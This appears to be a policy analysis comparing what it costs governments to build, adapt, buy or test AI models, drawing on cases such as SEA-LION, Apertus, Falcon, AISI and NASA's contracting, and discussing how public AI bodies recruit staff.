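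Singapore never intended SEA-LION to be a frontier model. The programme gave the country people with experience of training models from start to finish, and it produced data that a company might not have bothered to collect. Researchers used interviews to gather material on subjects such as rural farming and the lives of migrant workers, because little suitable text existed online. Thailand and Indonesia helped to build the data and train the models, and groups in the region have since made their own local variants. Lu and colleagues warn that a government model has limited value if its users prefer commercial alternatives, and they give no usage figures for SEA-LION.

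### Why Switzerland didn't

Researchers at Switzerland's public universities built Apertus partly to find out whether the country's newly opened Alps supercomputer could train a large language model. They also had a reason to start from scratch that Singapore lacked. Developers had trained most existing models on text without much regard for who owned it, and anyone who adapts such a model inherits that problem. The Swiss team wanted to show that a developer could respect data rights and still make a good model. It compiled its training data from public web crawls, filtered it to meet its own rules, and published the whole process along with the weights.

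Apertus came out in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Both figures are nearly the same as for Llama 3 70B. Training used 6 million chip-hours, which is 61 days if all 4,096 chips ran continuously.

Lu and colleagues' figures give a rough price for those hours. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million for the 2.788 million chip-hours behind its V3 model, and Olmo 3.1, a fully open American model, cost about $2.75 million for 1.376 million. Both work out at $2 an hour. At that rate, Apertus's chip-hours were worth about $12 million, and those for Singapore's version of Llama about $150,000. The true market price of Apertus's chip-hours was probably higher, since the Swiss chips were newer and more powerful than those used for V3 and Olmo 3.1.

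The $12 million leaves out most of what a government starting from nothing would have to pay for:

- Salaries, and the long work of filtering the data.
- Experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.2 to 4 would bring the total for compute to between $14 million and $48 million.
- Running the model for its users after release, and replacing it when it falls out of date.

Switzerland already owned the chips, so it didn't pay rent for them. But the run took up more than a third of the machine for about two months, keeping other scientists from using those chips.

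### The Emirates and the moving frontier

A third public programme once came closer to the frontier than either of these. In September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights that it had trained from scratch on about 3.5 trillion tokens. Its 2025 model Falcon-H1 has only 34 billion weights but was trained on about 18 trillion tokens. The institute has since trained Falcon-H1 further on Arabic.

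These models differ so much in size and data that it is easier to compare the computing that went into them. A standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is there because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. For Apertus this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴.

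| Model | Trained by | Weights used per token (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Operations (× 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Emirati public institute | 180 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Falcon-H1 (2025) | Emirati public institute | 34 | 18 | 3.7 |
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss public universities | 70 | 15 | 6.3 |
| SEA-LION v3, continued pre-training only | Singaporean public programme | 70 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
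| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | Chinese company | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | American company | 405 | 15.6 | 37.9 |

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model when Falcon 180B came out, took about 21 × 10²⁴ operations, so the Emirati institute was within a factor of six of the frontier in 2023. Its 2025 model used almost the same amount of computing as its 2023 model, while the leading companies had increased theirs. Apertus used more than either Emirati model, but only a sixth as much as Meta had used for its largest Llama 3 model a year earlier.

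The leading companies no longer publish such figures, so any comparison with the frontier in 2026 is rough. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If it gave a tenth of them to a single training run for 90 days, the run would take about 367 million chip-hours, roughly 60 times as many as Apertus. The share and the length of the run are guesses, but if both were halved, the run would still take about 15 times as many chip-hours as Apertus. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024, 40 times the $12 million for Apertus, although OpenAI's total covers several models.

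The amount of computing used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its quality. DeepSeek trained V3 with about half as many operations as the Swiss team used for Apertus, even though V3 has 671 billion weights, nearly ten times as many. This was possible because V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token. A company with good engineers can get more out of its chips than comparisons of computing suggest, and in principle so could a public laboratory that managed to hire such engineers.

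The Swiss team wanted Apertus to stay "within striking distance" of the best open models on standard tests, and to do especially well in languages that other developers neglect. According to Lu and colleagues, some of whom built it, Apertus leads in many individual languages. But for most of 2025 the best open models were six to ten months behind the closed ones, at least in AISI's cyber tests. Even if the team met its first aim, Apertus would have been further behind than that when it came out, and the frontier has moved a long way since.

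### What nobody has tried

Among these governments, only the Emirates has come close to training a frontier model, and that was three years ago. A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain why the others haven't tried. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, has 5,448 chips, more than the Swiss used to train Apertus, and they are the same type. Britain could have used it to train a national model, though not a frontier one.

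The British government employs its own people to test AI models but relies on private companies, which it supports, to build them. In November 2025 it set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, and the October 2026 Budget added £140 million for the unit to invest in promising British AI firms. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which announced the package, listed expanding home-grown firms and protecting the country from threats among the package's aims.

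That division of labour matches what public bodies have managed so far. AISI works on the newest models and has found flaws that their developers had missed. Public scientists have contributed to frontier safety research mainly by working with the companies that own the models. The Singaporean team can adapt a good model to languages that its makers neglected, and the Swiss team can train a respectable one from scratch. But neither country aimed to match the leading companies, so their models are weak evidence of what a state could do if it spent as much as those companies.

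## What would each route cost?

A state would have to spend roughly $10 billion a year, mostly on chips, to match a leading company's research. Buying access to a company's model would cost far less, however many questions officials typed into it. But a small adapted model can pay for itself within a single large agency.

### A budget for a state developer

The biggest cost is a data centre, and its size depends on whom the state wants to match. OpenAI's chips drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, about half of the company's computing that year went on research and development and the rest on serving users. A state laboratory without users could have matched OpenAI's research computing at that date with about 1 gigawatt.

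Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a typical American data centre of that size costs about $8.5 billion a year. This figure spreads the purchase price over the equipment's working life, with interest. A government would face a much larger bill upfront, as the estimated capital cost is $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

The yearly figure rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. A laboratory trying to keep up with the frontier would probably want new chips well before the seventh year, which suggests a figure in the upper half of that range. On the other hand, governments can usually borrow more cheaply than companies.

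Electricity is a surprisingly small part of the total. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other overheads add 14% to the power the computers use, that the computers run at 71% of capacity on average, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. For 1 gigawatt, that gives:

1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.6 billion a year

A country where industrial power costs three times as much would pay another $1.2 billion.

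Staff costs are harder to estimate. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the company's revenue per employee as $6.6 million over 12 months. Its revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and at most a few billion in the last quarter of 2025, which implies 5,000 to 5,500 employees. Many of them sell or support products, so a state laboratory could probably manage with fewer. If it employed 2,000 people at $500,000 each, including pensions and offices, they would cost $1 billion a year.

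That may be much too low. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, so the company's operating costs were about $17 billion. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships. The remaining $4.8 billion or so must cover most of the pay, including pay in shares, as well as legal costs and everything else. Annualized, that comes to nearly $2 million per employee. At that rate, 2,000 people would cost about $4 billion a year.

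| Item | Central estimate ($ billion a year) | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, buildings and upkeep | 7.9 | 6.4–12.4 | Epoch AI's total, less electricity |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 0.6 | The calculation above |
| Staff | 1.0 | 1.0–4.0 | 2,000 people at $0.5 million to $2 million |
| Data, security and other costs | 0.5 | 0.5 | A guess |
| Total | 10.0 | 8.5–17.5 | |

The table has no line for training because the cluster is for training, and a separate line would count the same chips twice. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, a one-gigawatt cluster would supply about 8 billion H100-equivalent hours a year. The guess in the previous section for one large training run was 367 million hours, less than 5% of that.

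Experiments take up much of the rest. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. At that ratio, a laboratory would need about 3.8 billion hours for each final run and the research around it, so two final runs a year would use nearly all of the cluster's capacity.

A state that wanted only one model could rent the chips instead. At $2 an hour per chip, the final run would cost about $730 million. Applying Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.2 to 4 for the total compute used in developing a model gives $0.9 billion to $2.9 billion, before salaries. Several governments could afford that, but the model would start to fall behind as soon as it was finished.

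### How this compares with what others spend

Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, and attributes the figure to testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If half of that still goes to research, OpenAI will spend three times as much on research compute as the state's cluster would cost.

Anthropic is a closer match. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is an annual rate of about $12 billion, against $8.5 billion for the state's cluster. The state would get somewhat more computing per dollar, because Anthropic rents its hardware and the rent includes the owners' profit. But Anthropic can afford to spend more on research as its revenue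 grows. It took in about $16.7 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than in the whole first half.

This growth is the main weakness of any fixed budget. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts and half are used for research, matching that research capacity would take 6 gigawatts, or about $51 billion a year at the same unit cost. The $10 billion would therefore have been enough to compete at the frontier at the end of 2025, but not since.

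Public AI budgets are far smaller than the $10 billion, which is a thousand times CAISI's yearly allocation and more than a hundred times AISI's. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in companies, started with up to £500 million. That would cover less than a month of the same spending.

### One customer or thousands

Private developers face the same large fixed costs but share them among their customers. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more. Serving its customers cost the company $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. After partner fees and marketing, 66 cents of each dollar remained for research and other costs. A state developer that serves only the state has to cover all its costs from that one customer.

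The amount of use at which building becomes as cheap as buying follows from three numbers. Let F be the state's fixed cost per year, p the price of a million tokens from a private developer, and c what it costs the state to process a million tokens on its own machines. If the state uses q million tokens a year, buying costs pq and building costs F + cq. The two are equal at

q* = F / (p − c)

If F = $10 billion, p = $10 and c = $3, the state saves $7 on each million tokens it processes itself. It would need to process about 1.43 quadrillion tokens a year to recover the $10 billion.

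To break even, a country with 5 million public employees would need each of them to use about 1.3 million tokens, or roughly a million words, every working day. Nobody reads or writes that much, so a government whose officials mostly put questions to a chatbot won't reach that level. AI agents could change this, because an agent working alone for hours processes far more text than a person does. In one set of cyber tests, AISI allowed a model up to 100 million tokens. If each agent task used that many, the government would break even at about three tasks per employee per year.

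But at $10 per million tokens, each of those tasks would cost $1,000, and the government's total bill at break-even would be $14.3 billion. That is slightly less than all of Anthropic's customers together paid it in the first half of 2026.

Measuring the break-even point in dollars also makes it easier to see what happens when prices change. The purchase bill at break-even is

pq* = F / (1 − c/p)

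so it depends only on F and on the ratio of the running cost to the price. If competition cuts both p and c by 40%, the bill at break-even stays at $14.3 billion, but the state has to use two-thirds more tokens to run it up. Cheaper AI therefore makes building harder to justify unless use grows at least as fast as prices fall, or the fixed cost falls too.

The example favors the state in two ways. First, it assumes that the state's chips are busy. If officials used them only during a 40-hour week, the chips would be idle three-quarters of the time, c could easily triple to $9, and break-even would rise to 10 quadrillion tokens. The laboratory could use some of that idle time by running experiments at night. Second, the example assumes that the state's tokens are as good as the developer's. If a weaker model needed twice as many tokens for the same task, each task would cost the state twice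 as much to run, and break-even would rise to 2.5 quadrillion of the developer's tokens. If it needed more than 3.3 times as many, building would never break even.

A state could also sell access to its model, as Lu and colleagues suggest, and recover part of the fixed cost from companies. This would help only if companies preferred the state's model to what they already use. According to market research that Lu and colleagues cite, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the market for business access in 2025. A state that entered this market would need a sales force and would compete with the firms it might still want to buy from.

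A state may still be willing to pay extra to build a model that no company can withdraw. By the formula, a government that uses 100 trillion tokens a year would pay $1 billion to buy them and $10.3 billion to produce them, so independence would cost an extra $9.3 billion a year. A legislature can reasonably ask whether a cheaper safeguard, such as keeping an open-weight model ready for emergencies, would be enough.

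### A small adapted model

Adaptation avoids nearly all of the fixed cost. The chip time for Singapore's 70-billion-weight model cost perhaps $150,000. Staff, data collection and testing would cost much more, so suppose F is $10 million a year.

| Case | F | p | c | Break-even tokens a year | Purchase bill at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier developer | $10 billion | $10 | $3 | 1.43 quadrillion | $14.3 billion |
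| The same, at Anthropic's ratio of serving cost to revenue | $10 billion | $10 | $1.46 | 1.17 quadrillion | $11.7 billion |
| Adapted model replacing an expensive one | $10 million | $10 | $3 | 1.43 trillion | $14.3 million |
| Adapted model replacing a cheap one | $10 million | $1 | $0.50 | 20 trillion | $20 million |

A large tax or benefits agency could reach the break-even volume in the third row. With 100,000 staff, it would need about 65,000 tokens per person per working day, which an assistant that reads long case files could use. But the third row applies only if the adapted model can do work for which the agency would otherwise pay $10 per million tokens. An adapted model is usually smaller and weaker than the best commercial ones, so the alternative is often a cheap commercial model. The last row is then the fairer comparison, and breaking even takes 14 times as many tokens.

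A government can't compare the cost of building a model with the cost of buying one when no company sells a good model for the job, as was the case with Lao and Khmer a few years ago.

Adaptation can also have value beyond the money it saves. Lu and colleagues argue that a modest programme gives a government the option of building something bigger later. They also argue that the skills come only from practice, so waiting makes it harder to catch up even as chips get cheaper. This is plausible for a country that may later want to train its own models. But the same argument could justify almost any small programme, so a government that relies on it should be able to say what it would do with the option.

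### What the sticker price leaves out

The purchase price understates the full cost of buying a model. Before an agency can use the model, it has to review the supplier's security, connect the model to its own network and train its staff. An agency that builds its own system has to do much of the same work, so a comparison of the two routes should count only the difference in these extra costs.

The price can also change. Lu and colleagues warn that a supplier may withdraw an introductory rate once a department has built its work around the product. In August 2025, the US General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would provide each agency with a year of its business version of ChatGPT for $1. An agency should budget for the ordinary price from the start, because a rate like that doesn't indicate what the service will cost in the third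 year.

The more it would cost an agency to switch suppliers, the more its current supplier can raise prices. If switching costs S and the agency expects to use q million tokens a year for another T years, the supplier can charge up to S/(qT) more per million tokens than a rival before switching becomes worthwhile. For example, if switching costs $5 million and the agency will use a trillion tokens a year for two more years, the supplier can charge up to $2.50 more per million tokens, a 25% premium on a price of $10. An agency with the same switching costs but a tenth of the use could face a premium of $25 per million tokens. Small users of deeply embedded systems are therefore the most exposed to price increases per token, although their total bills are smaller.

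Anthropic's revenue covers the cost of serving customers several times over, so it isn't losing money on each sale, though people often say that AI companies sell below cost and will eventually have to raise prices. But it made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, and it has promised to buy far more computing than its current revenue could support. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will average $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice its annual revenue at the second-quarter rate. If demand falls short, the company might raise prices, or cut them to fill idle chips. A government can't predict which, so it should want a price cap in its contract.

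A state that rented computing for its own laboratory would also risk paying for capacity it didn't use. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 whether it uses the capacity or not, and a state might have to accept similar terms to get a good rate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that overestimating growth by a year could bankrupt a company in his position. A state that made the same mistake wouldn't go bankrupt, but its taxpayers would pay for the unused capacity.

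Agencies sometimes have to switch models even when the price stays the same. Lu and colleagues note that the main suppliers replace or retire models within months to about a year, and an agency that relies on one has to test each replacement on its own work. Politics can also force a switch. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the company over military use, and courts have since disagreed about whether it had the authority to do so.

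Finally, the number of tokens is as uncertain as the price. An office that moves from a chatbot to agents may use many times more tokens for the same tasks. A budget based on last year's use would then be far too low, even if the supplier had cut its prices.

### Why good tests are getting expensive

Testing is still by far the cheapest way for a state to work on frontier models, but its cost is rising.

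An agent given a hard task, such as breaking into a test network, tries something, reads the result and tries again until it succeeds or reaches the tester's limit on tokens. Until late 2025, raising that limit made little difference because agents soon got stuck. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that newer models given 10 to 50 times the usual limit succeeded more often and solved some tasks that no model had solved before. A tester who stops at the usual limit may therefore report that a model can't do a task that it could do with more tokens.

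AISI then ran frontier models with large budgets on tests in software engineering, mathematics, healthcare and other fields, and reports that fixed-budget tests can understate what models can do there too. In a July 2026 briefing it warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The Decoder reports that AISI now tests models at several budgets and treats capability as a curve that depends on how much someone spends. This makes sense for a security body, since a hostile state could spend heavily on an attack that mattered to it.

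To roughly estimate the effect on a testing budget, suppose that a full assessment has 50 hard tasks, that the tester runs each one 10 times because results vary, and that a million tokens cost $10.

| Limit per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost of 500 attempts | Cost for 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | $20 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 100 million tokens | $1,000 | $500,000 | $10 million |

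At the higher limit, testing 20 models would use up CAISI's entire yearly allocation, leaving nothing for salaries. AISI could afford it, but the expense would be noticeable. The true cost may be lower, because agents often finish before the limit and developers charge less for text that a model has already processed. It may also be higher, because 100 million tokens may not be enough. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that AISI tested at that limit, was still improving when it reached it.

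Developers can give testers free access, which may be the only way a small public body can run such tests. But the company being tested then decides how thorough the tests can be. A government that pays for its own tokens avoids this problem, and even at the higher limit the cost is about a thousandth of that of running a state frontier laboratory.

### Are private firms cheaper? The case of NASA

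The calculations so far assume that a state could run a laboratory as efficiently as a company, which many people doubt. *The government has no business in AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that a public AI would be "enormously expensive and inefficient". It gives no estimate, and one of its main examples, the failed launch of the American health-insurance website Healthcare.gov in 2013, is weak because private contractors did most of the work. It is more convincing when it predicts that politicians would choose the site of a state data centre to please voters and would attach conditions that raised its cost.

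NASA offers a better test because it has paid for two human spaceflight programmes in different ways over roughly the same period. It owns the design of the Space Launch System (SLS), a large rocket for flights to the Moon, and reimburses its contractors' costs plus a fee, an arrangement known as cost-plus. Under Commercial Crew, NASA buys rides to the International Space Station from companies that own their spacecraft, mostly at prices fixed in advance.

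NASA's inspector general, the agency's independent auditor, estimated in 2021 that each of the first four flights of the Space Launch System (SLS) would cost $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground systems but excluding development costs. In 2019 the same office estimated that a Commercial Crew seat would cost about $55 million with SpaceX and $90 million with Boeing, so a flight with four astronauts would cost about $220 million or $360 million.

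SLS sends people to the Moon, which takes a far more powerful rocket than a trip to a station a few hundred kilometres up, so private firms are not necessarily 10 or 20 times cheaper. It is fairer to compare how much more NASA paid for each programme than planned. In 2023 the inspector general found that the SLS contracts for boosters and engines had grown by about $6 billion, from about $7 billion, and were running more than six years late. Under Commercial Crew, NASA had paid Boeing an extra $287 million by 2019, on a contract worth $4.2 billion.

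Private companies build SLS, so the comparison also isn't between public and private production. Boeing makes the SLS main stage, so it worked for NASA under both kinds of contract. The main difference was that NASA paid when things went wrong on SLS, whereas Boeing paid on Commercial Crew, where it had lost more than $2 billion by early 2025. The case is good evidence for fixed prices over cost-plus contracts, but almost no evidence about whether civil servants would have done better or worse.

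Fixed prices suited Commercial Crew for several reasons. NASA could state what it wanted in a sentence (take four people to the station and bring them back safely) and had engineers who could check whether a spacecraft could do it. It paid in stages as the companies reached agreed milestones. It hired two companies, so one could fail without ending the programme. SpaceX could also sell its rocket to satellite operators, which spread the fixed cost across more customers, as Anthropic's commercial sales do. By contrast, Congress had told NASA to reuse Space Shuttle parts and contracts for SLS where practical, which kept existing suppliers in work and limited NASA's freedom to seek cheaper ones.

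But fixed prices didn't ensure that Boeing delivered. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing didn't until 2024, and its capsule had so many problems that NASA brought it back without the crew. The price didn't stay entirely fixed either. NASA agreed to the extra $287 million partly to keep Boeing as a second supplier, and the inspector general judged $187 million of it unnecessary. With Boeing still not carrying astronauts in 2022, NASA ordered five more flights from SpaceX for about $1.4 billion, or roughly $72 million a seat. Inflation accounts for some of the increase from $55 million, but NASA also had no other American supplier.

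The NASA case applies well to buying access to an existing model. The argument for buying is stronger than it was for spacecraft, because the developer has already built the product and has thousands of other customers, several rivals sell something similar, and an agency can test the model on its own files before signing. The warning about Boeing also applies, because a second supplier protects the buyer only if its product works. An agency should therefore run some of its real work on the second model from the beginning.

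Paying a company a fixed price to train a new frontier model for the state would be much riskier. Most of the computing would go on experiments whose results nobody can predict, so a careful developer would ask for a large margin, and a careless one could lose money, as Boeing did on Starliner. Delivery would also be harder to define than it is for a spacecraft that has to reach the space station, because a model can meet every target in the contract and still be unsafe or out of date.

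Testing is the hardest of the four jobs to buy at a fixed price. A company paid the same fee however thoroughly it tests can save money by stopping early, and AISI's results suggest that testers miss dangerous abilities by stopping early. A contract could require a minimum number of tokens per attempt, which an auditor could check, but it would be harder to require the tester to use them well.

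## Can a government recruit and keep the people?

AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff for a fraction of what AI companies pay, so a government can recruit people to test frontier models. Recruiting a team to train one would be much harder, because few people have done it and the team would need all the necessary skills at once.

### What the jobs pay

In a 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) says most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a technical allowance. AISI also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension. That adds £21,613 a year, about half of what it would add if the allowance counted.

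The American government offers almost the same maximum salary as AISI, whose maximum is worth about $195,000. NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026), an advertisement for a post at CAISI, gives a range of $121,785 to $197,200. American law caps most civil servants' pay, including regional supplements, at the rate for level IV of the federal scale for senior officials, which is also $197,200 according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). In the 2026 Dallas pay table of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the top three steps of the highest ordinary grade all pay $197,200, so a specialist who reaches the first of them gets no raise for staying long enough to reach the other two.

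Federal pay scales don't bind government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories. The contractor can pay more, although the government limits how much of any one salary it will reimburse. The contractor can also keep paying staff when Congress fails to pass a budget. Glenn Lockwood writes in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that his employer did this when he worked on government supercomputing for a contractor. He has since moved to the AI industry.

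The leading AI companies pay far more than any of these. Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. That fits the earlier upper estimate of nearly $2 million a year per Anthropic employee.

Most of the pay difference comes from shares. Suppose an AI company offers an engineer on AISI's top rate $300,000 a year in salary and $700,000 a year in shares, valued on the day the company grants them. AISI's salary and pension contribution come to £166,613, or about $224,000. The table compares the two over a two-year stay, ignoring tax and any pension from the company.

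| What happens to the shares | Company | AISI | What the engineer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| They become worthless | $0.60 million | $0.45 million | $0.15 million |
| They keep their value | $2.00 million | $0.45 million | $1.55 million |
| They triple in value | $4.80 million | $0.45 million | $4.35 million |

The company's offer is better even if its shares become worthless. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, gave up something like the gain in the bottom row. He was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest, a decision he has called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. His shares would not have risen quite 225-fold, because Anthropic has issued new ones to later investors.

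Britain could afford to close this gap for a testing body. Matching the $1 million offer for 100 people would cost about £58 million a year, which would nearly double AISI's budget but is small for a government. The obstacle is political. Lockwood asks how the American government could justify paying AI staff more than the president, which it would have to do to compete.

### How AISI gets round civil-service norms

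AISI places its technical posts outside the British civil service's standard pay framework for digital, data and technology jobs, and an allowance makes up much of the salary. AISI's two highest levels have the same base salary, so the rise from £125,000 to £145,000 comes entirely from the allowance. This presumably makes high pay easier to approve, because the base salary stays close to what other officials earn. AISI tells applicants that they can spend the allowance like any other pay.

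AISI also takes people on secondment, on loan from other organisations. It says it has a "unique structure within the government" that lets it operate like a startup.

AISI also offers recruits unusual access to ministers and models. It advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Researchers can use models before release, have plenty of compute, and can publish some of their work. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that friction with the rest of government has decreased in many ways. In his experience, when people in government see an unusual way of working produce results, they tend to allow more of it.

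Security vetting still limits whom the AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire. Applicants for the 2026 programme manager's job should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. AISI reserves some engineering posts on chemical and biological risks for British nationals, who may also need a higher clearance that typically requires about ten years' residence. The pool of candidates is therefore smallest for some of the most sensitive work. Many other jobs are open to foreigners, and Xander Davies, who leads the team that tests models' safeguards by attacking them, is American.

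CAISI can bring in people without using the normal hiring process. Its 2026 job advertisement used a direct-hire power for cases of "severe shortage of candidates", which exempts it from rating and ranking applicants. It has also sought guest researchers and non-profit partners, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. But a recruit may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". That could easily put off someone with a secure offer elsewhere.

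### Mission or money?

Irving's career is a good example of how a mission can attract researchers to government. He led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says he made the move partly because coordination on AI is important and has too few resources. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to need a company's models and scale.

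He now thinks he was wrong. In *Reflections on AISI* he grants that some work is easiest inside a company, such as full-scale training by trial and error or research that needs complete access to the newest models' internals. But he argues that groupthink and shared habits confine the companies' safety teams to a narrow set of strategies, and that independent researchers can try others. Someone who agrees could take a government job to do research that a company might not do, as well as to influence policy.

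These attractions have limits. AISI's researchers don't learn how companies train their leading models, according to The Star, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Non-profits also offer independence, so they can compete with governments for people who want to do safety research outside a company. Irving is leaving AISI for family reasons to start a non-profit research organisation in California, though he will continue to advise AISI.

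Lockwood wrote his critique in response to a 2024 paper in which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposed that the American government build its own AI, from infrastructure to applications. The Accelerator expected a public programme to attract "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood replies that no such people exist in AI. He says he believes in the mission more than most people in big technology companies do, but that a government would also have to offer competitive pay and a workplace that supports its best performers. Otherwise, he argues, the people it trains will leave once they discover what they could earn elsewhere. He also thinks strong researchers hate working in slow organisations where weak colleagues keep their salaries for life, so higher pay alone wouldn't solve the problem.

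AISI's hiring record contradicts the strongest version of Lockwood's claim. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and they are good at the work: Davies's team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But AISI supports the rest of Lockwood's argument, since it has a clear mission, has worked hard to avoid the slow, rigid workplace he describes, and lacks only the competitive pay.

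Comparing AISI with CAISI also suggests that pay isn't decisive. Their top advertised salaries are within about $2,000 of each other, yet AISI looks stable while CAISI keeps losing its leaders. CAISI's staff have less reason to expect that their funding will last or that they will be able to publish their work. The local job market may explain some of the difference, because an American engineer can find a better-paid job at a leading developer without moving abroad.

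AISI's record on keeping people is harder to judge. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create it, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported. Two prominent departures in three years would be unremarkable in a research organisation, but they don't show how long the typical engineer stays or how many candidates refuse an offer. Some staff call their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which suggests they never planned a long career there.

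Mission may also become less effective at attracting staff as AISI grows, because the people who care most about the work probably join first and later recruits may need more money. AISI is about to test this with its extra £120 million. The Straits Times reports that the government is also spending £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will presumably compete with AISI for some of the same specialists.

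### Hiring testers and hiring trainers

A testing body can recruit from several professions. AISI's team for chemical and biological risks includes virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists as well as engineers. AI companies hire such scientists too, but probably offer few of them millions. AISI has advertised six-month research jobs for recent graduates. A testing body can also grow gradually, because each new tester can be useful before the rest of the team is hired.

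Lu and colleagues say that training a large model requires a rare combination of skills in data, infrastructure, training and red-teaming. They say people with experience of large-scale pre-training are "extremely scarce", as are specialists in the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently and in software such as Megatron, which spreads training across many chips. They add that the best engineers can earn pay packages like those of professional athletes.

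A shortage of specialists hurts a training project more than a testing body. Suppose each has 10 specialist posts, and the government has an 80% chance of filling each post and keeping the person for a year. The testing body would have 8 specialists on average and could do about 80% of its work. If the training project needs all 10, its chance of having them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even a 95% chance for each post would give only about a 60% chance of a full team. These figures are too pessimistic because real teams can cover for some absences, but a large training project does need several kinds of expert at once.

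Public bodies have still assembled teams that can train national models. The Swiss project behind Apertus could offer researchers a supercomputer and full publication, which some scientists find attractive. Lu and colleagues stress that strong research universities help a country produce and keep such researchers. But working on a model like Apertus only partly prepares a team for the much larger training runs at the frontier. For countries with limited expertise, Lu and colleagues recommend post-training an existing open model as the more practical choice.

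Lu and colleagues also suggest estimating the budget for building a model from scratch from the market value of companies that have built one, as a rough guide to what it takes to assemble a team. Market value is now a poor guide because, as their own warning about valuations implies, Anthropic's reported $900 billion mostly reflects expected future profits from customers. Using that figure would make any state project look impossible. The payroll estimate of $1 billion to $4 billion a year for 2,000 people is more useful, but it assumes that enough people would take the jobs.

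A state developer's mission might not attract the people who join AISI. They join to reduce the dangers of AI, and some would probably refuse to help a government build a more powerful model, especially for military use. Others might join a state developer out of patriotism. Vetting would also be a larger obstacle than at AISI, because a state developer would want to protect its model weights and might require clearance for most staff. That requirement could exclude many of the best candidates in a country that relies on foreign researchers.

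### Can a buyer without experts judge what it buys?

Contracting avoids most of these hiring problems, but a government still needs enough experts to choose a supplier and notice bad work. If all the interesting work goes to contractors, those experts have a reason to leave and follow it. Their leaving could be one cause of the loss of understanding that Sitaraman and Parek fear. The Vanderbilt paper raises the same concern and adds that in-house experts help a government get a fair price.

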